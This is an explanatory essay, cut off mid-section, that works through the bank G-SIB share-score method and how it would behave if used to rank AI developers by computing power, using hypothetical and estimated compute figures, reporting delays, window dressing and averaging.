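# Scoring AI developers by their share of a sample: what the global bank method implies when the frontier moves

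## How large banks are scored as shares of a sample

Each November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, publishes a list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. A G-SIB is a bank whose failure could damage the world's financial system, so it must hold extra capital. To identify these banks, regulators collect figures from a large sample of banks, add them up, and score each bank by its share of the total.

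A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and a government that wants to supervise some of them more closely than others needs a way to choose. It could rank them the way regulators rank large banks, by their shares of a sample. But AI changes much faster than banking. Computing power grows tenfold within a few years, new developers appear, and abilities that one company had first are soon available from others at lower cost. Scores based on shares may give odd results in such a field. The banking rules apply only to banks, so extending them to AI is a thought experiment, and it has to start with how the rules work on banks.

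### Why regulators rank banks by the harm of a failure

The owners and managers of a bank weigh its own profits and losses, but they have little reason to count what its collapse would cost other banks, foreign depositors or taxpayers. Economists call such costs externalities. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the scoring procedure now in force, and is a chapter of the international standards agreed by central banks and supervisors. The chapter starts from the problem of externalities and adds a second, moral hazard. When investors expect a government to rescue a bank, they watch it less closely, so the bank can take more risk and distress becomes more likely.

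The Committee therefore measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. Lenders likewise separate the loss they would suffer if a borrower defaulted from the chance of default. The score doesn't measure how well a bank is run, so a cautious large bank and a reckless one with the same figures get the same score. The score determines how much additional capital the bank needs, which is meant to make failure less likely at the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

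The Committee is concerned about damage across borders, so it uses the world economy as its frame of reference and scores whole banking groups, including their subsidiaries.

### From reported figures to a score

The method uses a sample, mainly the world's 75 largest banks, to represent the global banking sector. Each bank reports thirteen indicators for the end of its financial year. The indicators fall into five categories, each weighted 20%. The table shows the weights and the sample totals for the end of 2024. The totals come from the Basel Committee's page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, which lists them for every year since 2013.

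| Category | Indicator | Weight | Sample total, end-2024 (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 112,282 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries | 10% | 26,525 |
| | Liabilities to other countries | 10% | 21,778 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,305 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,117 |
| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | 20,204 |
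| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% | 227,864 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 3,448,906 |
| | Underwriting of shares and bonds | 3.33% | 9,105 |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 242,670 (fixed income); 250,876 (equities and other) |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 6.67% | 715,872 |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 756 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 4,445 |

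Total exposures are roughly everything the bank has lent, invested or committed. Assets under custody are securities the bank keeps safe for clients. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties agree directly instead of through an exchange. Level 3 assets have no observable market price, so the bank has to value them with its own models. Substitutability is a slightly misleading name, since a high score means that customers would find it hard to replace the bank.

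Next, the banks convert their amounts into euros at the exchange rate of 31 December. Any common currency would give the same shares, but movements between currencies change them. If the dollar rises against the yen during the year, American banks gain share and Japanese banks lose it, even if neither group has done any new business.

The Committee then adds up each indicator over all the banks in the sample. The result is the sample total, which regulators call the denominator. A bank's score on an indicator is its own amount divided by the sample total and multiplied by 10,000:

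share score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ sample total)

The multiplication turns the share into basis points, or hundredths of one percent. A bank with 3% of the sample total scores 300.

Suppose a bank had total exposures of 3,000 billion euros at the end of 2024. Dividing by the sample total of 112,282 billion gives a share of 2.67%, or a size score of 267 basis points. If the bank also had cross-border claims of 800 billion and cross-border liabilities of 500 billion, its shares of those sample totals would be 302 and 230 basis points, and its score for cross-border activity would be their average, 266. The other categories are scored the same way, except that within substitutability, custody and payments count twice as much as underwriting and trading volume.

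In 2013 the Committee found that substitutability had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody, so it capped that category at 500 basis points. If the bank in the example scores 230 on interconnectedness, 200 on complexity and 700 on substitutability, the cap cuts the 700 to 500. The bank's overall score is the simple average of its five category scores, rounded to a whole number, which is 293. Without the cap it would be 333, enough to raise the bank's capital requirement by half a percentage point.

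The cap also prevents a bank from reaching the cut-off of 130 on substitutability alone. Each category contributes a fifth of its score to the average, so substitutability can add at most 100 points. A bank with 6.5% of the sample's exposures would reach the cut-off on size alone. The Committee added the cap because the formula gave unwelcome results for a few specialised banks, and the rules commit it to looking for a way to remove the cap.

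Equal weights also hide large differences in sensitivity. Another billion euros of Level 3 assets, which are hard to value, raises a bank's overall score by about 0.9 points, because the whole sample holds only 756 billion. Another billion of total exposures raises it by less than 0.02. A euro of Level 3 assets therefore counts about fifty times as much as a euro of total exposures, even though total exposures have three times the weight. In any score of this kind, how much each unit counts depends heavily on the sample totals as well as on the openly chosen weights.

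Each bank's score also depends on the other banks' data. The Basel Committee points out that when one bank corrects a mistake in its data, the scores of all the others change, because the Committee divides by a total that includes every bank's figures.

### Cut-off, buckets and judgement

A bank becomes a G-SIB when its score reaches 130 basis points. The Committee sorts G-SIBs into buckets, each 100 points wide, and a bank's bucket determines how much extra capital it must hold. This capital must be common equity, which absorbs losses first, and regulators state the requirement as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets.

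| Bucket | Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

The bank in the example, at 293, would fall in bucket 2. The last step in the table is twice as large as the earlier ones, and if a bank outgrew the highest bucket, the Committee would add another above it. This is meant to ensure that a bank always has a reason not to become more important. For the same reason, the Committee publishes the totals, the cut-off and the individual banks' figures, so that a bank can work out how a change in its business would affect its score.

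Banks can use that knowledge for window dressing, which means shrinking the reported figures around the reporting date and letting them grow back afterwards. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to curb this practice and opened a consultation on a review of the scoring method.

Supervisors may add a bank that scores below the cut-off, or propose a different treatment for one above it, but the Basel Committee expects such cases to be rare. Supervisors must base the case for an adjustment on the damage that the bank's failure would do, and support it with documents and verifiable figures. They cannot cite how risky the bank is or how good its home country's arrangements are for winding up failed banks. They could cite a planned restructuring, because no indicator captures it well.

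A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the requirement than to raise it, while a foreign supervisor needs a stronger case to raise it. The Committee says this is because it sets minimum standards. The rule also makes it harder for supervisors to give in to the temptation to go easy on their own country's leading banks or burden those of other countries. After any adjustments, the Committee makes recommendations, and the FSB and national authorities make the final decision. American regulators also calculate a second score, which uses fixed numbers in place of the sample totals.

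### The list of November 2026

The FSB released its latest list on 25 November 2026. It has 29 banks, the same ones as the year before, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). Only two changed bucket. BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG) moved down from bucket 2 to bucket 1. Walker's *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas's extra capital requirement rises from 1.5% to 2%, while MUFG's falls from 1.5% to 1%.

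Most of the banks are in the two lowest buckets, with sixteen in bucket 1 and seven in bucket 2. Five are in bucket 3, JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4, and bucket 5 is empty. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) lists the five in bucket 3 as BNP Paribas, Bank of America, Citigroup, HSBC and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China.

The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) also contained the same banks as the 2024 list, so the membership has not changed for three lists running. Three banks changed buckets in 2025, with Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moving up and Deutsche Bank moving down (FSB, 2025). In both years the FSB attributed the movements to changes in the banks' own activities and named complexity as the category that contributed most. This may be partly because the sample total for Level 3 assets is small, so a modest change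 in a bank's Level 3 assets can change its score a lot.

The list's stability is some evidence that the method suits large banks. It is weaker evidence that the method works in general, because three years of little change among large, old institutions are not much of a test for a relative score.

### What the method would need in order to score AI developers

To score AI developers, a regulator would first need something to count, and the closest equivalent to a bank's total exposures is probably computing power. Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train an AI model, that is, to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Large models need so many that people write the figures as powers of ten. A training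 run of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times, or one order of magnitude, larger than one of 10²⁵. The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given date or, where the measure is compute, the largest training runs.

Unlike the bank indicators, compute doesn't need to be converted between currencies, but it measures only size. Some of the other categories have plausible counterparts. Interconnectedness might be the number of businesses that run their products on a developer's models, and substitutability the difficulty of moving those products to a competitor's models. Complexity is harder to translate because for banks it stands for the time and cost of winding up a failed institution, and it is far from clear what a regulator would wind up at an AI company.

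A bank fails when it can no longer meet its obligations, and all thirteen indicators describe the consequences of such a failure. An AI developer could fail in the same sense, and its customers would lose a service they depend on. But a model could also do serious damage while its developer was in excellent financial health. Computing power might help measure both dangers, though the number of dependent customers is much more informative about the first. A regulator would therefore have to decide which harm the score is for before choosing the indicators.

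The cut-off for designating a bank as a G-SIB is a score of 130. Suppose a sector has six developers, A to F, with 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4 units of computing power, 100 in all. Their share scores on this one indicator are 4,000, 2,500, 1,500, 1,000, 600 and 400, so even F, the smallest, scores about three times the banks' cut-off. F's score is high because the sample is small. The average score among six developers is 1,667, whereas in a sample of 75 banks it is about 133 before the cap, close to the cut-off. A regulator that applied the banks' cut-off would designate all six developers, so it would not separate the larger ones from the smaller ones.

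## The arithmetic of share scores

The six developers, A to F, have 100 units of computing power between them. Computing power is the only indicator and there is no cap, so each developer's score is its units divided by the total, times 10,000. The scores range from 4,000 for A, which has 40 units, to 400 for F, which has 4.

Bank regulators had a practical reason to divide by the sample total. Payments run to quadrillions of euros and Level 3 assets to billions, so nobody can sensibly average the two until they are on a common scale. In 2011 the Basel Committee gave comparability as one reason for using shares. It also wanted the score to reflect the structure of the banking system rather than the economic cycle. A regulator that scored AI developers on computing power alone would have only one indicator, so it would have to rely on the argument about structure. Shares do filter out growth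 common to the whole sector. If all six developers doubled their computing power, no score would change.

### One developer's gain is the others' loss

The six scores add up to 10,000 whatever amounts the developers have, because each score is a share of the same total. If A buys 10 more units and the others buy none, the sample total rises to 110 and A's score rises by 545 points, to 4,545. The other five lose 545 points between them: 227 for B, 136 for C, 91 for D, 55 for E and 36 for F. Each loses one eleventh of its score, because its own amount is unchanged and the total is 10% larger.

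The cap and the rounding change this sum slightly for banks, but their scores depend on each other in the same way. *Policy options for addressing window dressing in the G-SIB framework* (Torstensson and Welz, 2023), an article for the European Central Bank, describes how the sample total shrinks when some banks shrink their reported figures at the end of the year, which raises the scores of banks that did nothing. If A could cut its computing power to 20 units on the reporting date, its own score would fall to 2,500, while B's would rise to 3,125 and F's to 500. A bank that expects others to do this therefore has a reason to do the same, if only to keep its own score from rising.

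To see how large the distortion was, Torstensson and Welz estimated scores for 18 large European banks from quarterly data. For the eight G-SIBs among them, these estimates differed from the official year-end scores by 7 points on average, and the largest upward difference for any bank was 38. Because they had no quarterly figures for banks in the rest of the world, their estimates mostly reflect the effect of a bank's own year-end shrinking on its score and miss much of the effect of other banks' shrinking.

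### How growth changes a score

When a firm grows, its new score follows from two growth rates, its own and that of the sample total:

new score = old score × (1 + firm's growth) ÷ (1 + growth of the total)

A score therefore rises only if the firm grows faster than the total. According to the Basel Committee, the sample total for exposures rose from 104,258 billion euros at the end of 2023 to 112,282 billion a year later, an increase of 7.7%. If a bank started with a size score of 200 and its exposures grew by 5% in euros over that year, its score would have fallen to 195.

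Some commenters on the Basel Committee's first proposals worried about the reverse case, in which a bank shrinks but gets no credit because the other banks have shrunk too. In 2011 the Committee agreed to freeze the totals for three years at a time. It dropped the plan in 2013, before any capital requirement depended on the scores. It explained that it could not adequately remove the effect of exchange rates from frozen totals, and that scores might jump when it updated them.

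A large firm also makes up much of the total, so its own growth pushes up the number that it is divided by. If A grows by a small percentage and the others stand still, the total grows by A's share of that percentage. What remains for the score is approximately

growth of score ≈ (1 − firm's share) × firm's growth

If A, which has a share of 40%, grows by 10%, its score rises by 5.8%, from 4,000 to 4,231. The same percentage growth would raise the score of F, which has a share of 4%, by 9.6%, from 400 to 438. In points, however, A gains 231 and F only 38. A's growth also lowers every other score by nearly 4%, while F's lowers every other score by 0.4%.

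Real bank scores show a similar pattern. Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics*, a study of the method's first ten years, found that smaller banks' scores change more in percentage terms and larger banks' scores change more in points. But the formula can explain very little of the difference in percentages. JPMorgan Chase has the highest score, which is at most 529, the upper limit of bucket 4, or about 5% of the total. Its size therefore reduces the percentage growth of its score by roughly a twentieth, compared with two fifths for A, so experience with banks is a poor guide to how a share score behaves when one firm makes up a large part of the sample.

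The same damping applies when a firm shrinks. To halve its score, F would have to give up 51% of its computing power, while A would have to give up 62.5%, going from 40 units to 15. If a high score brought burdensome obligations, the largest developer would get the least relief for each unit it gave up.

Mergers are simpler, because the scores of the merging firms add up. If B bought C, the new company would have 40 units and a score of 4,000, level with A, and no other score would change. If B built 15 new units instead, it would also reach 40, but the total would rise to 115. B would then score 3,478, and A's score would fall from 4,000 to 3,478.

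UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse in 2023 was a merger of this kind, but the scores of real banks don't add up as exactly. Claims that the two banks hold on each other disappear once they report as one group, and another bank can take the free place in the sample. A break-up divides the score. If A split into four independent companies with 10 units each, each would score 1,000. A bank cannot divide its score by moving business into subsidiaries, because regulators score the whole group.

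### When one developer pulls away

Now let A grow from 40 units to 400 while the other five stand still. The sample total rises from 100 to 460.

| Developer | Units before | Score before | Units after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4,000 | 400 | 8,696 |
| B | 25 | 2,500 | 25 | 543 |
| C | 15 | 1,500 | 15 | 326 |
| D | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 217 |
| E | 6 | 600 | 6 | 130 |
| F | 4 | 400 | 4 | 87 |

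A has ten times as much computing power, but its score has only slightly more than doubled. The other five scores have each fallen by 78%. E is now exactly at the banks' cut-off of 130, and F is below it, although F still has the same 4 units, models and customers. F falls below the cut-off when A reaches about 249 units, a little over six times its starting amount.

Whether F should drop out depends on what the regulator is worried about. If it wants to find the developers whose collapse would disrupt the most business, F's lower score may be reasonable, since F now has less than 1% of the sector's computing power. If it wants to find developers whose models could help someone do serious damage, the lower score is misleading, because F's models are as capable as before.

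If A grew tenfold again, to 4,000 units, its score would rise only 13%, to 9,852, because no score can exceed 10,000. B's would fall to 62, leaving A as the only developer above the banks' cut-off. A regulator that looked only at A's score could easily miss the tenfold expansion. To detect it, the regulator would have to compare A's score with the others. Dividing by the total discards the amounts of computing power but preserves the ratios between firms, so A's score is 10 times F's at the start, 100 times after the first expansion and 1,000 times after the second.

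### Why a cut-off of 130 belongs to the bank sample

Because the scores add up to 10,000, only so many firms can reach any given cut-off. At 130 points the limit is 76, since 77 firms with 130 points each would need 10,010. (The Basel Committee rounds 129.5 up to 130, so strictly speaking 77 banks could just fit.)

The average score is 10,000 divided by the number of firms, so it falls as the sample grows. The cut-off is just under the banks' average of 133, so a G-SIB is roughly a bank with more than an average share of the sample. Only 29 banks are on the list, largely because the biggest ones pull the average above what most banks score. For the six developers, the same cut-off is only about a thirteenth of the average, and a developer would fall below it only with less than 1.3% of the sector's computing power. The buckets would also fit poorly, since A, at 4,000 points, would be in bucket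 39, and the Committee has so far needed only five.

The Basel Committee arrived at the cut-off of 130 by looking at banks' scores. In July 2011 it calculated trial scores for 73 banks and drew a provisional line between the 27th and the 28th, based on how the scores clustered. A supervisor used its judgement to add one more bank, making 28. The highest possible score was then 5, so today's cut-off would have been 0.065. In 2013 the Committee changed the maximum to 10,000 and decided to fix the cut-off using data for the end of 2012. It described the decision as a policy judgement informed by empirical analysis.

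A regulator of AI developers could also look for a gap in the scores, but with six firms the result depends on how it measures the gap. Measured in points, the widest gap is between A and B, so the regulator would designate only A. Measured as ratios, two gaps tie for the widest, because B has 1.67 times as much computing power as C, and D has 1.67 times as much as E. The regulator could then designate either two developers or four, depending on which of the tied gaps it chose.

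It could instead raise the banks' cut-off to 1,625 points, which keeps the same ratio to the average. A and B would be above that. It could also designate the smallest group of developers that together have 80% of the computing power, or any developer with at least 5%. The table compares these choices before and after A grows to 400 units.

| Way of setting the cut-off | Designated at the start | Designated after A's growth |
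|---|---|---|
| Banks' cut-off (130 points) | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C, D, E |
| At least 5% of the total (500 points) | A, B, C, D, E | A, B |
| Smallest group with 80% of the total | A, B, C | A |
| Banks' cut-off scaled to the average (1,625 points) | A, B | A |
| Widest gap in points | A | A |

With the ratio method included, a regulator could reasonably argue for designating any number of developers from one to six. Each method also has an arbitrary element. If the regulator required the list to cover 90% of the computing power instead of 80%, D would join it. If the regulator added a tiny seventh developer to the sample, the average would fall, the scaled cut-off would drop to 1,393, and C would exceed it without having changed.

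Some arbitrariness in the cut-off is tolerable. The Basel Committee could check its cut-off against a list of banks that supervisors already knew well, and the cut-off has remained usable because the bank sample changes slowly. A regulator of AI developers could also decide which developers it wanted to supervise and then choose a cut-off that included them. But after a change like A's, four of the five methods in the table would leave only one or two developers on the list. A regulator that still wanted to supervise C would have to choose a new cut-off, which would mostly reflect a decision it had already made.

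Agreeing on a bank's score does not determine how much extra capital it must hold. EU countries also designate banks that matter to their own economies and set extra capital requirements for them. Using figures for December 2018, the European Banking Authority (EBA) found that one country imposed the maximum requirement of 2% on a bank with a score of 742, while some banks with high scores had requirements close to zero. National authorities still make these decisions. The requirements they reported during 2025 ranged from 0.25% to 3%, according to an EBA statement carried by Mondo Visione.

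### Ranks, market shares and concentration

Share scores can change without any change in rank. A's growth changes all six developers' scores but leaves their order the same. The two measures are easy to confuse, and the Basel Committee itself said in 2011 that its indicators produce a robust ranking of banks. A rule based on rank, such as designating the top five, always produces the same number of names, while a cut-off score can produce any number up to its limit. In practice the bank method has behaved much like a rule based on rank. Libertucci and colleagues count 29 or 30 G-SIBs in every year they studied, and 25 banks were on every list from 2013 to 2022. The lists changed little because the banks' shares were stable, and shares would not be stable in a sector with a developer like A.

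A share score isn't a market share either, because the sample is not the whole market. Libertucci and colleagues call the sample a self-contained universe and compare it with a wider group that includes other banks with exposures above 200 billion euros. Between 2013 and 2022, banks outside the sample increased their share of the wider group's Level 3 assets from 2% to 14%. A bank that had 5% of the sample's Level 3 assets in both years would have kept the same score on that indicator, while its share of the wider group's Level 3 assets fell from 4.9% to 4.3%. Market shares also usually measure sales, and an AI developer can have a great deal of computing power but few paying customers.

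Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. For the six developers it is 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 36 + 16, or 2,602. The index is easy to mistake for a share score because both have a maximum of 10,000. It equals the average of the share scores, weighted by developer size. Unlike the sum of the scores, which is fixed, the index rises as the sector becomes more concentrated. A merger of B and C would raise it to 3,352, and A's growth to 400 units would raise it to 7,609. A regulator could use the index as a warning that its cut-off no longer suits the sector, but it would still need the individual scores to decide which developers to supervise.

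## Fast growth and the delay between measurement and score

Regulators always score a sector as it was on some past date, and this matters more the more the sector has changed since. Large banks grow slowly. According to the Basel Committee, the sample total for exposures rose from 66,313 billion euros at the end of 2013 to 112,282 billion at the end of 2024, or about 4.9% a year. At that rate, tenfold growth takes 48 years. It would take 31 years for assets under custody, the fastest-growing of the indicators with figures for the whole period. The largest annual rise in total exposures was 15.7%, in 2021, and in 2017 the total fell by 3.8%.

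### How fast AI computing grows

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the same central figure. At five times a year, compute grows tenfold in 17 months, and across the likely range this takes 15 to 20 months.

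Total AI computing capacity grows more slowly. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it grows 2.6 times a year, or tenfold in 29 months. Training runs have outpaced capacity partly because they last longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of their growth since 2018 to longer training times.

These growth rates also change. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A regulator therefore couldn't reliably update an old figure by multiplying it by a fixed growth rate.

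### What developers disclose and what outsiders infer

Banks report their figures under common instructions, and supervisors check them. Few of the figures for AI developers are produced this way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI as the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time. OpenAI gave it as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

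To convert electrical power into computing power, Epoch AI has to assume which chips OpenAI uses. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that it uses the power each type of chip draws and the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year, which is inferred from Nvidia's revenue and chip prices. Counting individual machines could not replace this estimate, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of known systems, covered only an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity.

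The evidence is thinner for the other developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) bases its figure for Anthropic partly on an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. Google and Meta own a lot of computing power, but they also use it for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers, so Epoch AI has to guess how much goes to their frontier AI divisions.

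The table gives its estimates for the end of 2025, in thousands of H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The last column shows what the share scores would be if these five developers were the whole sample.

| Developer | Central estimate (thousands) | 90% interval (thousands) | Share score among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 2,845 |
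| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 2,584 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 1,942 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 1,626 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551–700 | 1,004 |

As with banks, an error in one developer's figure changes every score. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its interval and the other estimates were right, it would score 3,594 and OpenAI would score 2,457. If Google DeepMind were at the bottom, it would score 1,816 and OpenAI would score 3,139. OpenAI's score would differ by 682 points between the two cases, even though its own estimate is the same in both.

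Shares of the world total are no more certain. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but customers need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI's share would be 11% in the first case and 15% in the second. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world total. Ownership differs from use because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

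Outsiders know least about the training runs themselves. The largest run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the largest are now about ten times that size, but developers have disclosed too little for outsiders to check. A regulator would need the power to demand these figures before it could calculate a reliable score.

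### From year-end data to a requirement

Even with good data, the banking procedure takes a long time. For the 2025 list, most banks reported figures for 31 December 2024. Supervisors review the data from June to August, and the Basel Committee calculates the scores in August. The list came out on 27 November 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list*, 2025). According to the FSB, if a bank moved up a bucket, its higher capital requirement starts on 1 January 2027, two years after the measuring date. The next list's requirements replace it a year later, when the figures behind it are three years old.

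The latest list follows the same calendar. BNP Paribas (2026) announced that its new requirement is based on data for 31 December 2025 and applies from 1 January 2028.

The next table shows how many times larger each quantity would become over these delays if it kept growing at its recent rate.

| Delay after the measuring date | Banks' exposures (4.9% a year) | AI computing capacity (2.6 times a year) | Largest training runs (5 times a year) |
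|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months: list published | 1.04 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 24 months: higher requirement starts | 1.10 | 6.8 | 25 |
| 36 months: next requirement replaces it | 1.15 | 18 | 125 |

The figures for AI may turn out too high. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading developers will have to slow down, take over most of the world's AI computing power, or both. But even if capacity only doubled each year, it would quadruple during the delay before a requirement began.

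Old data distort a share score less than the table suggests, because growth common to all developers cancels out. The distortion comes from differences in growth, which are much larger in AI than in banking. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of that total rose by about a third in one year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers start with a joint share of 20% and keep outgrowing the total by that margin. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

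Differences of this size can reverse the order of developers before a requirement takes effect. According to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their computing power grew at the same rates from the central estimates for the end of 2025, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in the spring of 2027. But requirements based on the end-2025 figures would begin in January 2028, with OpenAI still ranked first. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, since the two companies may pay different prices, but the gap between the companies is small enough for the example to be realistic.

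The banking calendar also delays higher requirements until the January after next, while lower ones take effect at once unless national authorities delay them. This asymmetry is modest for banks. Among the six developers, A's growth to 400 units pushed F below the banks' cut-off. Under the same calendar, F's obligations would end immediately, while A's heavier obligations would start more than a year later.

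### What the measuring date does to the six developers

Suppose A makes that jump shortly before 31 December, which leaves B with a score of 543. In March B also grows tenfold, from 25 to 250 units. This raises the total to 685, and B would now score 3,650, but the list published in November still shows 543. The list also includes E, which was at the cut-off of 130 in December but would score 88 after B's growth.

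The order in which developers grow matters as much as the delay. If B had grown in December and A in March, the sector would look the same by April, but the list would show B at 7,692 and A at 1,231. B, the smaller of the two, would appear more than six times as large as A.

Differences in reporting dates cause a related problem. For the 2025 list, four Australian banks reported figures for 30 September 2024, the Canadian banks for 31 October, and the Indian and Japanese banks for 31 March 2025. A bank growing at 4.9% a year changes little in six months, but a developer whose computing power grows fivefold a year would report 2.2 times as much in March as in September. AI developers would therefore all have to report for the same date or period.

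### Averaging over a year or longer

A regulator can rely less on a single date by averaging. If B has 25 units from January to March and 250 from April to December, its average for the year is about 194. If A stays at 400 all year and the other four are unchanged, B scores 3,082 on yearly averages.

Averaging adds further delay, because a yearly average describes a developer roughly as it was in the middle of the year. The average is 98% of the year-end figure for a bank growing steadily at 4.9% a year, but only 50% for a developer growing fivefold. This would not affect shares if all developers grew at the same rate, but when rates differ, averaging understates the fastest growers, which are probably the ones a regulator most wants to notice. Letting some countries report averages and others year-end figures would also be a mistake, because a fast-growing developer could then halve its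 reported computing power by being in a country that uses averages.

Averaging over several years smooths out more of the jumps, but the result depends on whether the regulator averages scores or units. At three year-ends (the starting position, after A's growth and after B's growth), F scores 400, 87 and 58. The average is 182, which keeps F above the cut-off even though its yearly score has been below it for two years running. If the regulator instead averages the units first and then calculates the shares, F scores 96 and drops out. Averaging units gives more weight to the later years, when the total is larger, while averaging scores weights each year equally. In a sector that barely grows, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

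More frequent scoring would probably help an AI regulator more than averaging over long periods. Large American banks already submit their systemic risk data every quarter, although regulators calculate the scores once a year. With quarterly averages, a developer growing fivefold a year would report about 82% of its latest figure, and no single day would decide its score. The regulator could also shorten the wait before obligations begin. Banks need time to build up capital, but developers would need much less time to prepare to report incidents or admit inspectors. The drawback of frequent scoring is that developers near the cut-off might enter and leave the list several times a year.

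### How banks shrink at the end of the year

The case for averaging bank data rests mainly on window dressing. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal published in March, cites several studies in which some American and foreign G-SIBs reported lower amounts at the end of the year than at other times. One of them, by Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), found that American G-SIBs cut their over-the-counter derivatives at year-end by more than other banks did. Many banks might wind down contracts in December for ordinary reasons, but a larger cut at the banks whose capital requirement depends on the score suggests that the score is part of the motive. G-SIBs differ from other banks in other ways too, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The Federal Reserve adds that year-end reductions can disrupt liquidity in some markets.

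American banks currently report nine indicators as of the last day of the quarter, and their scores use the values for 31 December. Under the proposal, G-SIBs would report daily or monthly averages, and both American scores would use averages over the calendar year. Daily averages would generally apply to derivatives, to trading and available-for-sale securities, and to assets and liabilities within the financial system. Banks can easily adjust these positions around a reporting date, and they already keep much of the daily data for other purposes. The Federal Reserve chose the frequency for each indicator by weighing the risk of unrepresentative figures against the work of collecting the data.

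### Whether a developer could time a training run

No regulator has scored AI developers by their shares, so there is no record of how they respond to a measuring date. How they could respond would depend on what the regulator counted.

Total capacity would be fairly hard to hide. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power under long contracts, according to Epoch AI, so it could not briefly return the chips. But a fast-growing developer could postpone new deliveries. If its capacity quadruples every year, moving December's additions to January would reduce its measured capacity at the end of the year by 11%. It could also rent chips to another developer. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Applied to the estimates for the end of 2025, that contract would cut SpaceXAI's score from 1,004 to 514 and raise Anthropic's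 from 1,942 to 2,432. Nothing suggests that the companies made the deal to influence a score, but it shows how quickly a contract can shift capacity between developers.

A developer could much more easily adjust the computing power it uses for training on a given day, by pausing its training runs or switching the chips to answering customers' requests for a few days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so a large part of its activity could disappear from such a measure overnight. A yearly total would remove most of the benefit of doing this. Stopping all training for a week would lower the total by about 2% and set the developer back a week.

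The weakest measure would be the largest training run completed in each calendar year. A developer could keep a run out of one year's figures by finishing it on 2 January instead of 30 December. The next year's sample total would probably be several times larger, so the same run would earn a much smaller share. If the developer completed a larger run later that year, the postponed one would never count.

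## Whether systemic importance is relative or absolute

Now suppose all six developers grow tenfold. A goes from 40 units of computing power to 400, F goes from 4 to 40, and the total rises from 100 to 1,000. Every share score stays the same, so a regulator could not tell from the scores that the sector had grown.

For some purposes this is the right result. The argument for it has three steps:

1. The harm from a firm's failure depends on how much of the system the firm makes up.
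2. The system's capacity to absorb a failure grows with the system.
3. If all firms grow equally, therefore, none of them becomes more important.

The Federal Reserve reasons similarly when it treats systemic risk as relative, and the argument works fairly well for banks. How well it works for AI developers depends on which system and which harm the regulator has in mind.

### Replacing a failed developer

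When a firm fails, its customers need someone else to serve them. To take over all of its work, the surviving firms have to expand by

required expansion = failed firm's share ÷ (1 − failed firm's share)

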